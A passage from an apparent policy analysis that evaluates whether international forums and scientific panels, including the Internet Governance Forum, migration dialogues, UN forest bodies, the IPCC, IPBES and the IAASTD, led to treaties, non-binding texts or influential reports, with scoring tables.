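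Caeiro and colleagues call the Internet Governance Forum "a key driver" of the growth in Africa's internet exchanges. They say global meetings first spread the idea, regional forums then discussed funding, and national ones brought competing companies together with regulators. By their figures, Africa had barely 12 working exchanges in 2007 and 53 in 2023.

The dates when exchanges opened allow a simple check. The counts in this table come from the Internet Society's *Moving Toward an Interconnected Africa* (2021).

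| Years | Exchanges founded in Africa | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 2 | |
| 2001–2005 | 8 | |
| 2006–2010 | 6 | The IGF's first five meetings; the Internet Society starts its own exchange programme |
| 2011–2015 | 18 | The African Union starts its exchange project in 2012 |
| 2016–2020 | 14 | |

The pace of building internet exchanges did not rise in the IGF's first five years. It tripled in the next five, after other organisations had started programmes to build them. *Vers une Afrique interconnectée* (Kende, 2021), the French edition of the Internet Society's full report, links the peak to three things, none of them the IGF: the society's programme, a yearly African meeting of network operators that began in late 2010, and the African Union's project.

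The Kenyan exchange, a favourite example of the benefits, also opened too early. It dates from 2002, before the Tunis summit.

If Africa had kept adding exchanges at the earlier pace of eight every five years, it would have gained 24 between 2006 and 2020, which is a rough estimate of what would have happened without the IGF. It actually gained 38. The difference of about 14 reflects all the new influences together, including the Internet Society, the African Union, the IGF and the growth of the market. The IGF and the other bodies probably account for fewer than 14, because internet use was rising quickly and more exchanges would have become worthwhile anyway.

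Supporters could reply that the effect took time. An interviewee from Africa recalled speaking about internet exchanges on several IGF panels between 2007 and 2012, and people who met there may have gone on to build them. The African Union's project may also owe something to those conversations, since Caeiro and colleagues say its funding followed from the positive results of the IGF process. However, Agence Ecofin, an African news agency, reports that the money came from an EU-Africa fund and the government of Luxembourg. The project also supplied training and technical help that a forum could not.

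Market rules also mattered. An exchange needs at least three networks, so it is of little use in a country with one dominant telecoms company. Kende considers the first step to be opening the market to competition. The IGF may have helped to persuade some regulators, and a speaker at the 2018 meeting said that Bosnia's national forum had led to an exchange there. Comparing African countries with and without active national forums would be a better test of whether the forums helped, but neither study did this.

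The IGF probably sped up some exchanges by giving engineers easy access to officials. Most would very likely have opened without it.

### Who paid for the studies

The British government commissioned *Net Effects* to inform the 2025 review. The team says it set out to document how the IGF "has generated a positive impact", which is a narrower question than whether it had one. It chose interviewees who had attended at least two meetings or had long been leaders in the field, and gave priority to people with roles in the IGF. Unsurprisingly, 93% supported renewal. Chris Buckridge, who co-wrote the report, also co-chaired a strategy group within the IGF's advisory group.

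The main source on African exchanges worked for the Internet Society and was well placed to know what happened. He credited the IGF even though his employer ran a large exchange programme of its own. But the society also has an interest in the forum's reputation, because it has funded the IGF since the beginning (Internet Society, *Making the Most of the Internet Governance Forum*, 2026).

This means nobody in the process had the job of looking for failures. The findings may still be correct, and few people outside the IGF would have known enough to answer the questions.

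The claim also grew stronger as others repeated it. ICANN and the Internet Society wrote that relationships and advice from IGF discussions had contributed to the growth. InternetNZ, New Zealand's domain registry, wrote in its summary, *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum*, that the growth "came from sharing ideas at IGF sessions".

### The critics' case

Milton Mueller, a professor who works with the Internet Governance Project, attended the 2015 meeting and thought the IGF was wasting its potential. The end of US supervision was then the biggest question in internet governance, but he complained in CircleID's *IGF 2015* (2015) that the programme gave it two workshops and no main session, and had nothing on the related reforms to make ICANN accountable. He blamed an advisory group that he thought was too close to the established internet organisations. He wanted each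 main session to work on a specific problem and end with a recommendation.

His account seems to conflict with the idea that the IGF steered the transition to its conclusion, at least in 2015. Caeiro and colleagues also found that discussion dipped that year, which they attribute to the start of formal negotiations. This would make sense if the forum helps people explore a question but matters less once negotiations start.

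By 2025 the Internet Governance Project wanted to end the whole summit process and turn the IGF into an independent body outside the UN. It argued that commercial and private efforts had produced at least 90% of the growth in digital access that the summit had called for. The group favours self-governance by the internet's own institutions, so it had reason to play down the UN's contribution. Still, most of the work on African exchanges happened outside the IGF, which is consistent with the group's argument.

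APC's columnist is more sympathetic and considers the IGF a decent place for discussion. The columnist's main criticism is that people with markedly different views tend not to come. Many governments don't send anyone to a meeting that makes no decisions, and China is poorly represented for its size. Speakers say approvingly that nobody in the room will disagree with them.

Insiders make similar points. *Beyond permanence* (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026), which Anriette Esterhuysen co-wrote after chairing the forum's advisory group, warns that permanent status could entrench the IGF's existing limitations. At the online meeting it reports on, a leader of one dynamic coalition said that few people know of the work done between meetings and that this work rarely influences policy.

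Defenders of the IGF usually argue that it is useful because it lacks power. Participants in *Net Effects* said that officials speak more freely when they aren't negotiating a document. APC agrees in its column that giving the IGF a role in decisions would bring the bargaining over texts that stifles debate elsewhere. Diplomats in the autonomous weapons talks have spent weeks on single words, which gives this argument some support.

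But candour is only an advantage if somebody later acts on what they heard. An Australian participant in the 2026 discussion suggested a voluntary process to develop recommendations on one or two topics a year, which the IGF could then send to decision-making bodies. This would test whether those bodies act on what they receive, and the Tunis mandate already allows it.

### The failure of enhanced cooperation

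The Tunis summit's other, more ambitious idea was enhanced cooperation, which was supposed to let governments, "on an equal footing", carry out their responsibilities for international internet policy. BTW Media's *Enhanced cooperation* points out that the text did not name an institution to do this. States could therefore agree on the phrase even though some expected a new intergovernmental body and others thought existing organisations were enough.

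A UN working group tried to settle the matter in 2013 and 2014 and failed. In 2015 the Assembly asked for a second group to recommend how to put enhanced cooperation into practice. That group met from 2016 to 2018 and, according to the Internet Governance Project, led to no substantive action. It scores "nothing" on the outcome scale. In its 2025 text, the Assembly recalled the group's work and repeated the commitment to enhanced cooperation but did not say how to carry it out.

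The Internet Governance Project thinks the idea could never have worked, because companies and engineers already make much of the internet's public policy and governments can't define a separate role for themselves. A simpler explanation is that the states content with the existing system had nothing to gain from a new body. Either way, the failure weakens one criticism of the IGF, because states that could not agree on any institution with authority over the internet in 2005 or in the next thirteen years were unlikely to have given that authority to the IGF.

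### Migration: from dialogue to a compact

Many governments also did not want the UN to regulate migration. Countries that receive migrants feared losing control of their borders, while countries of origin wanted better treatment for their citizens abroad. In September 2006 the General Assembly held its first High-level Dialogue on International Migration and Development. It lasted two days and produced only a summary by the Assembly's president.

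The dialogue's main result was another forum for discussion. Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed a standing forum, and Belgium hosted the first meeting of the Global Forum on Migration and Development in 2007. Governments run it outside the UN system and do not negotiate texts there. These limits reassured states that would have refused to join a stronger body.

A second high-level dialogue, in October 2013, went a little further. The Assembly adopted by consensus a short declaration that called on states to protect the human rights of all migrants, whatever their legal status. The declaration set no targets and created no body to check whether states complied.

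Events outside the forum prompted serious negotiations. In 2015 more than a million refugees and other migrants reached Europe by sea. At a UN summit in September 2016, all 193 member states responded with the New York Declaration, promising to negotiate a global compact on migration and adopt it in 2018.

The United States pulled out of work on the Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration in December 2017, before the formal negotiations began. Mexico and Switzerland led six rounds of talks, and governments settled the text in July 2018. The compact has 23 objectives, such as better data, less dangerous routes and fairer recruitment. Its text states that it is not legally binding and confirms each state's right to set its own migration policy.

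Even so, the migration compact became more controversial than many treaties. Opponents argued that courts and campaigners would use it to create new obligations. Belgium's largest governing party left the coalition over it. More than 160 states adopted the compact in Marrakesh on 10 December 2018, and the Assembly endorsed it nine days later by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Israel, Poland and the United States voted against. Switzerland, which had helped lead the talks, abstained because its parliament wanted to debate the text first.

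The compact credits the two earlier dialogues and the Global Forum with having "paved the way" for the New York Declaration. The claim is reasonable, though diplomats tend to be generous in such passages. Officials had spent a decade discussing the same subjects, and by 2018 they knew which points other governments would not compromise on.

However, ten years of talks had not led to negotiations before the crisis of 2015. The New York Declaration also started work on a separate compact on refugees, which the Assembly adopted in December 2018 as well, although refugees were outside the Global Forum's main concerns. The comparison is imperfect because the refugee talks had a treaty and a UN agency behind them, but it suggests that the crisis and the promise to negotiate mattered more than the years of dialogue.

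### Forests: an instrument in place of a treaty

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, many rich countries wanted a forest convention. Malaysia, India and other developing countries saw it as an attempt to control resources on their territory and doubted that the rich countries would pay for conservation. The countries settled for a list of principles that was not legally binding.

The UN then set up three bodies in a row:

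- the Intergovernmental Panel on Forests, from 1995 to 1997;
- the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests, from 1997 to 2000;
- the United Nations Forum on Forests, which began in 2000 and still meets.

Unlike the IGF, the forest forums were meetings of governments, which could agree on texts. The first two forums produced about 270 "proposals for action", including one that each country should have a national forest programme. In neither forum could governments agree on whether to negotiate a treaty.

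The third body's mandate kept the question of a convention open by giving the body five years to consider recommending the terms for a "legal framework on all types of forests". Canada and several European states still wanted a convention, but Brazil and the United States were among those against it, and the May 2005 session ended without agreement. The high seas working group later faced much the same choice and recommended a treaty after ten years.

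In 2006 the forum gave up on a treaty for the time being and agreed on four global objectives, the first being to reverse the loss of forest cover. It also decided to write a voluntary text, the Non-Legally Binding Instrument on All Types of Forests, which the forum adopted in April 2007 and the General Assembly adopted that December. The instrument asks states to adopt national programmes, protect more forest and report on progress. In 2017 the Assembly added a strategic plan with a target of increasing the world's forest area by 3% by 2030.

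The world is still losing forest, though more slowly. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, estimated in 2025 that the net loss had fallen from more than 10 million hectares a year in the 1990s to about 4 million in the latest decade. The UN forum probably deserves little credit for this. Part of the change came from tree planting in countries such as China, and governments had other reasons to act, including climate policy and pressure from buyers of timber, beef and soya.

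The contrast between forests and the high seas probably stems more from the subject than from the design of the talks. No state owns the high seas, so a treaty there does little to limit any government's control over its own territory. Forests almost always lie inside a country's borders, so a binding rule would restrict what its government could do with its own land.

### Score

The count for the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) starts with the Tunis Agenda, and the count for migration starts with the first dialogue. The count for forests starts with the first panel and covers all three bodies.

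| Process | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Governance Forum (2005) | Continuation only | Continuation only | Influential report |
| Migration dialogues (2006) | Continuation only | Non-binding text | Non-binding text |
| Forest panel and forums (1995) | Non-binding text | Non-binding text | Non-binding text |

The IGF's 20-year grade is borderline because it depends on the manual that Brazil's regulator cited, and one dynamic coalition produced that manual, not the forum as a whole. Without the manual, the IGF's grade would be "continuation only" at all three dates.

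The migration grades are based on the 2013 declaration, so they don't depend on how much the dialogues contributed to the compact. The forest bodies' early grades are based on the proposals for action. If the count began with the UN Forum on Forests in 2000, the five-year grade would fall to "continuation only".

These cases suggest that a forum produces more than reports only when governments negotiate a text themselves. On forests, the same body could host both discussion and negotiation, and it adopted the instrument little more than a year after states had stopped arguing about a treaty. On migration, governments had to start separate negotiations. The IGF has no way to move from discussion to negotiation, since most of its participants don't represent states. Its new dialogue among governments could provide one, but only if those governments choose to negotiate there or take its ideas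 to a body that can.

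## The climate and biodiversity panels: when reports shape agreements

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988, and the biodiversity panel IPBES, created in 2012, publish scientific reports. Several major agreements cite these reports or repeat their findings. Governments had usually decided to negotiate before the relevant report came out, so the reports influenced what the agreements contained more than whether they existed. A similar assessment of agriculture, finished in 2008, had little visible effect.

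### How the panels produce a report

The panels do no research of their own. The IPCC's 195 member governments meet about twice a year and elect a bureau of scientists to lead the work (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025, *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*). Unpaid experts write the reports. Each full round of reports takes five to eight years, but the UN's AI panel has to report every year.

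The IPCC's procedures (2013) set out four main steps:

1. Scoping: a meeting of experts drafts an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead and agree on the scope, schedule and budget.
2. Authors: governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The bureau chooses from these lists and can add others, aiming for a range of views, regions and experience.
3. Review: outside experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then comment on a second draft. The panel later publishes the comments with the authors' replies.
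4. Approval: governments go through a short "summary for policymakers" line by line and agree on the wording. They accept the long chapters behind it as a whole, without debating each line.

According to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet, after governments accept the chapters, authors can make only minor edits and changes that keep the chapters consistent with the approved summary. The wording governments agree on for the summary can therefore lead to changes in the chapters it is supposed to be based on.

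IPBES (the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services) copied most of this design. Its member governments also approve the summaries and accept the chapters, according to an IPBES guide, but its assessments draw on Indigenous and local knowledge as well as published science. A single assessment is a large project. For the one on business and biodiversity, which governments approved in February 2026, 79 experts from 35 countries worked for three years and covered more than 5,000 references, according to the Global Land Programme's *IPBES Business and Biodiversity Assessment report recognizes two key GLP contributors*.

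### What governments change in the summaries

Line-by-line approval developed from the IPCC's first report, in 1990. *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter by Hughes, recounts that the working group on climate science won approval for its summary at a friendly three-day meeting with delegates from 35 countries. The session on the overall report was much harder. The American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet delegation wanted a mention of possible benefits for farming, and Brazil brought a new study disputing the role of tropical deforestation. The session ended at four in the morning, a day late, with most delegates shouting at each other on the podium.

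Authors attend the approval sessions and judge whether each proposed change matches the chapters. This makes it hard for a government to insert an unsupported claim, but governments can still make a sentence vaguer or have it deleted. In 2023 the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that weakened the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

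Approval also gives developing countries a say they often lack earlier in the process. Fourteen countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the last two rounds, and the United States, Germany and Britain supplied about a third. Hughes describes the approval session as the place where developing countries can contest how the richer countries' scientists framed the problem.

The main argument for approval is that governments will find it hard to dismiss a text they have agreed on. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits approval with securing political support from all the member governments, but lists slowness and softened wording among its drawbacks. Hughes and her co-authors similarly conclude that the people who have to act on an assessment should help make it.

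Support secured in this way can be shallow. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and were only willing to "note" it. Approval settles what the panel has found, but it does not commit a government to welcome the findings or act on them.

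### The 1990 report and the climate convention

The General Assembly was considering a climate treaty before the IPCC had written anything. In December 1988 it asked the new panel to examine, among other things, "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate". A year later it supported preparations for negotiations.

The panel finished its first report in August 1990. That December, the Assembly created a committee to negotiate a convention and told it to take the panel's work into account. Hughes and colleagues describe the report as the basis for the talks. The documents show a clear link between the report and the convention, but not that the report caused governments to want one.

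The report also had more influence on the treaty's goal than on its commitments. The convention, which states adopted in May 1992, aims to stabilise the amount of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The panel's scientists had calculated that keeping atmospheric carbon dioxide at its 1990 level would require immediately cutting emissions from human activities by more than 60%. But the convention only asked richer countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels. It set no binding target, mainly because the United States opposed one.

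Other events also pushed governments towards an agreement. A severe drought and heatwave in the United States in 1988 brought climate change to public attention. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer had shown that a treaty on the atmosphere could work, and the Earth Summit in Rio in June 1992 gave negotiators a deadline. States would probably have agreed on some kind of convention without the IPCC, but they might have spent much longer arguing about whether the problem was real.

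### The 1995 report and the Kyoto Protocol

The sequence was similar for the Kyoto Protocol, which set the first binding limits on richer countries' emissions. The convention's members agreed to negotiate stronger commitments in April 1995, months before the IPCC approved its second report at the end of that year. The report's best-known conclusion was that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate".

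The finding helped supporters of binding limits. In July 1996 ministers at the climate conference in Geneva issued a declaration that endorsed the report and called for legally binding targets. The United States announced its support for such targets there. Several states, including major oil exporters, objected to the declaration, so the conference took note of it without adopting it.

The clearest link between reports and agreements is technical. A tonne of methane warms the planet more than a tonne of carbon dioxide, so a treaty that covers several gases needs a way to compare them. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, uses the conversion values in the IPCC's 1995 report. It also requires governments to measure their emissions with methods the panel has accepted.

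Governments settled the size of the cuts by bargaining, and the panel had not recommended any of the figures they agreed on. Richer countries were to reduce their emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The European Union accepted a cut of 8%, while Australia won the right to increase its emissions by 8%. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, mainly because large developing countries such as China and India had no targets.

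The protocol let countries count some of the carbon that forests and soils absorb, a controversial rule that governments had agreed to for political and economic reasons. In 1998 they then asked the IPCC for a special report, which supplied a scientific basis for applying the rule.

The panel has had less success with findings about how countries should share emissions cuts. In 2007 its third working group, which covers ways to reduce emissions, published a table of how developed and developing countries might divide the cuts. Negotiators took it up at that year's conference in Bali, where people called it the "Bali Box". *The Politics of Approval* recounts that the table influenced the discussion, but negotiators rejected the approach.

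### The 2018 report and net-zero targets

Negotiators asked for the report on 1.5°C. Small island states had long wanted a limit of 1.5°C, and the 2015 Paris Agreement included it as an aim alongside a limit of "well below 2°C". Scientists had paid the lower limit little attention until then, and the Paris conference invited the IPCC to report on it in 2018.

The climate panel found that keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. At net zero, people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit.

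In November 2021 the climate conference in Glasgow adopted a pact that repeats these numbers almost exactly, including the 45% cut and the 2010 baseline. This is the strongest written link between an IPCC finding and an agreement in any of these cases, because the pact could hardly have taken that combination of figures from anywhere else. The pact recognises what meeting the limit requires but does not oblige any country to cut its own emissions by 45%.

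The IPCC report also contributed to a change in British law. In April 2018 a minister announced that Britain would seek new advice on its long-term emissions target once the report was out. A week after the report's release in October, the government asked its independent climate advisers whether Britain should aim for net zero. They recommended reaching it by 2050, and in June 2019 Parliament made that the legal target, replacing the earlier one of an 80% cut. The report gave the government an occasion to review the target and much of the evidence for changing it, although the government was already planning the review before it knew the findings.

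Many other governments set similar targets over the next few years, but the report's contribution to these is harder to judge. The Paris Agreement already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and Sweden had passed a law in 2017 to reach net zero by 2045. Solar and wind power were also getting much cheaper, and school strikes for the climate spread across the world from late 2018. The strikers often quoted the report, so its influence partly overlaps with theirs. The report probably did most to make 2050 the standard date.

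### The pollinator assessment

IPBES published its first assessment, on bees and other pollinators, in February 2016. The assessment found that more than three-quarters of the leading types of food crop depend at least partly on animal pollination, and that crops worth $235–577 billion a year rely directly on it.

That December, the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity welcomed the assessment and adopted a decision that encouraged governments to promote farming practices that help pollinators and to reduce the risks from pesticides. A group of mostly European countries, led by the Netherlands, launched a coalition to protect pollinators at the same conference, and their declaration drew on the assessment. In 2018 the convention's members adopted a plan of action on pollinators that runs to 2030.

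But concern about bees was already high. American beekeepers had reported losing whole colonies without explanation from 2006, and the convention had run an international pollinator initiative since the early 2000s. The best-known law on the subject, the European Union's 2018 ban on the outdoor use of three insecticides, relied on the EU food safety agency's own reviews. The EU had first restricted those insecticides in 2013, before the assessment existed. IPBES deserves some credit for the convention's later work and the coalition, but little for the ban.

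### The Global Assessment and the Kunming-Montreal framework

The IPBES Global Assessment of May 2019 estimated that about one million animal and plant species were threatened with extinction. It ranked five direct causes of the loss of nature: changes in land and sea use, overexploitation such as overfishing, climate change, pollution, and invasive species.

In December 2022 the convention's members adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, a non-binding set of 4 goals and 23 targets. Its opening section cites the Global Assessment and quotes the assessment's estimate of species at risk. This is firm evidence that negotiators used the assessment to explain why the framework was needed.

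The assessment's influence on the targets is harder to trace. Several of them address the five causes, but so did the previous targets, which governments agreed in 2010, before IPBES existed. The most prominent new target is to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. The assessment did not recommend a percentage. Conservation scientists and campaigners had promoted the 30% figure separately, and a coalition of governments led by Costa Rica and France made it a priority.

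The framework would also have existed without the assessment. The 2010 targets expired in 2020, and the convention's members had started work on a replacement in November 2018, six months before the Global Assessment came out. IPBES probably made the problem more prominent and gave negotiators an agreed description of it, which they could use without debating the science again.

IPBES is due to finish a second global assessment in 2028, which should also inform talks on what follows the framework after 2030, according to IISD's *IPBES assessments seek to inform action to combat biodiversity loss*.

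### How governments use IPBES

Twelve external reviewers examined IPBES in 2025 and found that it was much better at producing respected reports than at getting governments to use them. Their *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025) draws on 195 survey responses and on interviews and group discussions with more than 110 people. The table shows some of the survey results.

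| Statement about IPBES | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| It is scientifically independent and credible | 89% |
| It recognises and respects Indigenous and local knowledge | 89% |
| It is relevant to policy | 88% |
| It treats different kinds of knowledge and regions in a balanced way | 78% |
| Its review process is effective | 73% |
| It selects experts in a transparent, balanced and inclusive way | About 60% |

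These figures are probably too favourable to IPBES, because the survey went to people who already followed or took part in its work. Authors and fellows (early-career experts attached to the author teams) were less satisfied, with only 56% considering the review process effective.

The reviewers found several reasons why governments made limited use of the assessments. Some respondents thought the summaries were too long, complex and academic. National officials often lacked the staff or training to work out what a global report meant for their own country. The assessments used IPBES's own concepts and terms, which the staff of environmental treaties had to translate, and sometimes arrived too late for the treaties' decisions. The biodiversity convention had a set procedure for considering the reports, but IPBES's relationship with other treaties was uneven.

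In an earlier survey of government delegates, begun in 2015, European delegates saw a lack of relevant data and methods as a major barrier to applying one of IPBES's core concepts, "nature's contributions to people", in national policy.

IPBES itself has collected little evidence of its effects. The reviewers examined 45 indicators that it uses to track its work on training, data and policy support. Of these, 34 counted activities or immediate products, such as meetings, participants and downloads, and ten measured short- or medium-term results. The only indicator of long-term impact was how often treaty bodies' documents mention IPBES assessments, which does not show whether any government changed its policy.

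In February 2026 member governments asked for a costed plan to carry out the reviewers' recommendations and for new indicators that cover impact, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026). Better indicators would help, but it would still be hard to separate IPBES's influence from everything else that affects a government's decisions.

### An agriculture assessment with little follow-up

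The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) had many of the same strengths as the two panels. The World Bank and the UN's food and agriculture agency started it, and five other international bodies sponsored it. Its director, Robert Watson, had chaired the IPCC. About 400 experts wrote the reports, which went through outside review before being submitted to governments for approval.

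Governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008 to approve the assessment's findings. The central message was that farming could not continue as before. The assessment called for more support for small farmers and for methods that protect soil and water, and gave a cautious view of how much genetically modified crops could help poor countries.

The assessment lost important supporters over this last point. The biotechnology companies Monsanto and Syngenta had already withdrawn, complaining that the drafts treated their technology unfairly. Fifty-eight governments approved the final summary, but Australia, Canada and the United States, all major food exporters, did not fully endorse it.

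World food prices were close to a peak in April 2008, and there were food riots in several countries, so poor timing does not explain the weak response. Governments responded to the food crisis mainly through other channels, such as the G8's 2009 promise of $20 billion for farming in poor countries. The World Bank's own major report on agriculture, published six months before the assessment, also competed for the same readers.

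Some later UN studies cite the IAASTD, and campaigners for ecological farming still use it. But no major agreement or law clearly resulted from it, and governments did not turn it into a permanent panel. Unlike the IPCC's reports and the Global Assessment, it had no treaty body to take up its findings, so even a well-received report would have had no obvious forum to act on it.

### Relevance, credibility and fairness

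A common explanation for such differences is that an assessment has influence when its users find it relevant, credible and fair. It is relevant if it answers a question they face in time for them to use the answer, credible if they trust the evidence and the experts, and fair (researchers usually say "legitimate") if they think the process took account of their interests and views.

This account comes from a Harvard University research project whose main results appeared in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson. The researchers compared cases in which assessments had more or less influence, including planning for sea-level rise in Maine and Hawaii, seasonal climate forecasts for farmers in Zimbabwe and groundwater management on the US Great Plains. In another case, officials and experts in India distrusted early global climate assessments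 that few Indians had helped to write.

One finding was that users can judge the same report very differently. This was true of the IAASTD, which many developing countries and campaign groups thought was fair, but biotechnology companies and some exporting countries did not.

Comparing cases is a reasonable way to study a few large assessments, but it is not a strong test. The researchers usually knew how influential a report had been when they judged its qualities, so they could easily conclude that an ignored report must have lacked relevance or seemed unfair. The cases were also too few and too varied to show how much each quality matters.

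The IPBES review fits poorly with the theory. Almost nine in ten respondents considered IPBES credible and relevant, yet the reviewers still found that governments made too little use of its work. The theory could still hold if, as is plausible, most respondents were not the officials who decide policy, and those officials find the reports much less relevant. But a theory that can be defended this way is difficult to disprove. The three qualities seem to help reports gain influence without guaranteeing it.

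These qualities can also conflict. IPBES has tried faster assessments, which should make reports more timely, but the 2025 reviewers heard concerns that the shorter schedule left less time for review and for including different kinds of knowledge. The IPCC now faces a similar conflict on a larger scale.

### The dispute over the next climate reports

The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake", a review of the world's progress on climate change, every five years. The next one ends in late 2028, and many governments want all three main reports of the IPCC's current round to be ready for it. But other governments support a schedule that would publish the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions after the stocktake. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the loudest supporters of that schedule, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), a specialist climate news site's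 report on the panel's October 2026 session.

Supporters of a later schedule say developing countries need more time to contribute research and review the drafts. Opponents see this as a tactic to keep inconvenient science out of the stocktake. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that "a handful of countries" kept delaying the reports. Both motives may be present. The fairness argument has some basis, because a few countries dominate the writing, but a report loses much of its relevance if it arrives after the decision it was meant to inform.

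The October session, in Addis Ababa, was the sixth in a row to end without an agreed schedule. Governments also failed to agree on a budget, which threatened to stop the work at the end of the year. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they settled the 2027 budget on 4 December but postponed the schedule to a meeting in Singapore in March. The panel said its work could now continue, but Robert Vautard, who co-leads the working group on climate science, called that statement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

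The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments agreed on a schedule by the end of 2026. Governments are now very likely to miss that deadline, so at least one of the reports will probably come too late.

### The US withdrawal from both panels

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including both panels. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), says membership is "contrary to the interests of the United States". It also covers the 1992 climate convention.

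The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part. In practice, a government leaves by no longer participating, and the United States had already begun to do this. In March 2025 it missed a session of the panel for the first time since 1988, and it nominated no authors for the current reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal. IPBES said in January that it had not yet received formal notice of withdrawal. By its February session, its chair was asking other members to help fill the financial gap the United States had left, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports.

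The IPCC's most immediate problem is money. The United States has provided roughly $67 million, about 30% of all voluntary contributions and more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor. Other countries covered the gap when the first Trump administration cut its payments in 2017. They may find that harder this time, because contributions from governments and organisations were already falling in 2025.

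American science is still well represented. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from US institutions in the current round. Universities and other organisations nominated them, and philanthropists and a group of American universities are helping to pay for their travel. But the US government will have no say in the wording of the summaries while it stays away.

The dispute over the IPCC's schedule began in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so the US withdrawal did not cause it. The withdrawal may even remove one source of objections in approval sessions. The larger risk comes after a report is published, because a government can more easily dismiss a summary it took no part in approving.

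### Score

The counts for the IPCC and IPBES start in the year each was created, and the count for the agriculture assessment starts in 2004, when governments met to launch it.

| Body | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (1988) | Influential report | Influential report | Influential report |
| IPBES (2012) | Influential report | Influential report | |
| IAASTD (2004) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

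The IPCC comes closest to a higher grade at five years, because its 1990 work included a list of possible elements for the climate convention. But that list mostly set out options, and a separate committee chose among them and drafted the treaty, so the panel does not meet the test for "binding rules".

IPBES's five-year grade is based on the biodiversity convention's 2016 decision on pollinators and the coalition that formed at the same conference. This evidence is modest compared with the evidence for the IPCC's grade. IPBES's ten-year grade is much more certain because of the Kunming-Montreal framework.

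The IAASTD's grade is the least certain, because a search of national farming programmes might find one that drew directly on its report. Even a small programme would raise the grade to "influential report".

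## How often such bodies produce rules, reports or nothing

Sixteen of the bodies and processes above are at least ten years old. By their tenth year, two had produced a treaty and another five had produced an agreed non-binding text. The rates are lower in a longer list of disarmament expert groups, many of them obscure. A treaty on the question studied followed the reports of about one group in 16, and a non-binding text followed those of about one in four.

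### The cases so far

The table lists the bodies by age. It leaves out the separate score for the arms trade expert group, because including it would count the same process twice.

| Body or process | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space committee (1959) | Non-binding text | Binding rules | Binding rules |
| IPCC (1988) | Influential report | Influential report | Influential report |
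| Forest panel and forums (1995) | Non-binding text | Non-binding text | Non-binding text |
| First cyber expert group (2004) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| High seas process (2004) | Continuation only | Influential report | Binding rules |
| Agriculture assessment, IAASTD (2004) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Internet Governance Forum (2005) | Continuation only | Continuation only | Influential report |
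| Arms trade process (2006) | Influential report | Binding rules | Binding rules |
| Migration dialogues (2006) | Continuation only | Non-binding text | Non-binding text |
| Second cyber expert group (2009) | Influential report | Influential report | |
| IPBES (2012) | Influential report | Influential report | |
| Third cyber expert group (2012) | Non-binding text | Non-binding text | |
| Fourth cyber expert group (2014) | Non-binding text | Non-binding text | |
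| Second group on enhanced cooperation (2015) | Nothing | Nothing | |
| Fifth cyber expert group (2016) | Nothing | Nothing | |
| Autonomous weapons group (2016) | Non-binding text | Non-binding text | |
| First cyber open-ended group (2018) | Non-binding text | | |
| Sixth cyber expert group (2019) | Non-binding text | | |
| Cybercrime committee (2019) | Binding rules | | |
| Second cyber open-ended group (2020) | Non-binding text | | |

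The grades add up as follows.

| Grade | 5 years (20 bodies) | 10 years (16 bodies) | 20 years (9 bodies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Non-binding text | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Influential report | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Continuation only | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The share of bodies with a treaty rises from 5% at five years to a third at 20, but the three columns cover different sets of bodies. Among the nine oldest bodies, none had a treaty after five years, two had one after ten and three after 20. The cybercrime committee is the only body that produced a treaty within five years, and it had a mandate to write one from the start.

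These 20 cases are not typical. People write about bodies that achieved something or failed in an interesting way, and nine of the cases deal with cyber security or cybercrime.

### Disarmament expert groups since 1958

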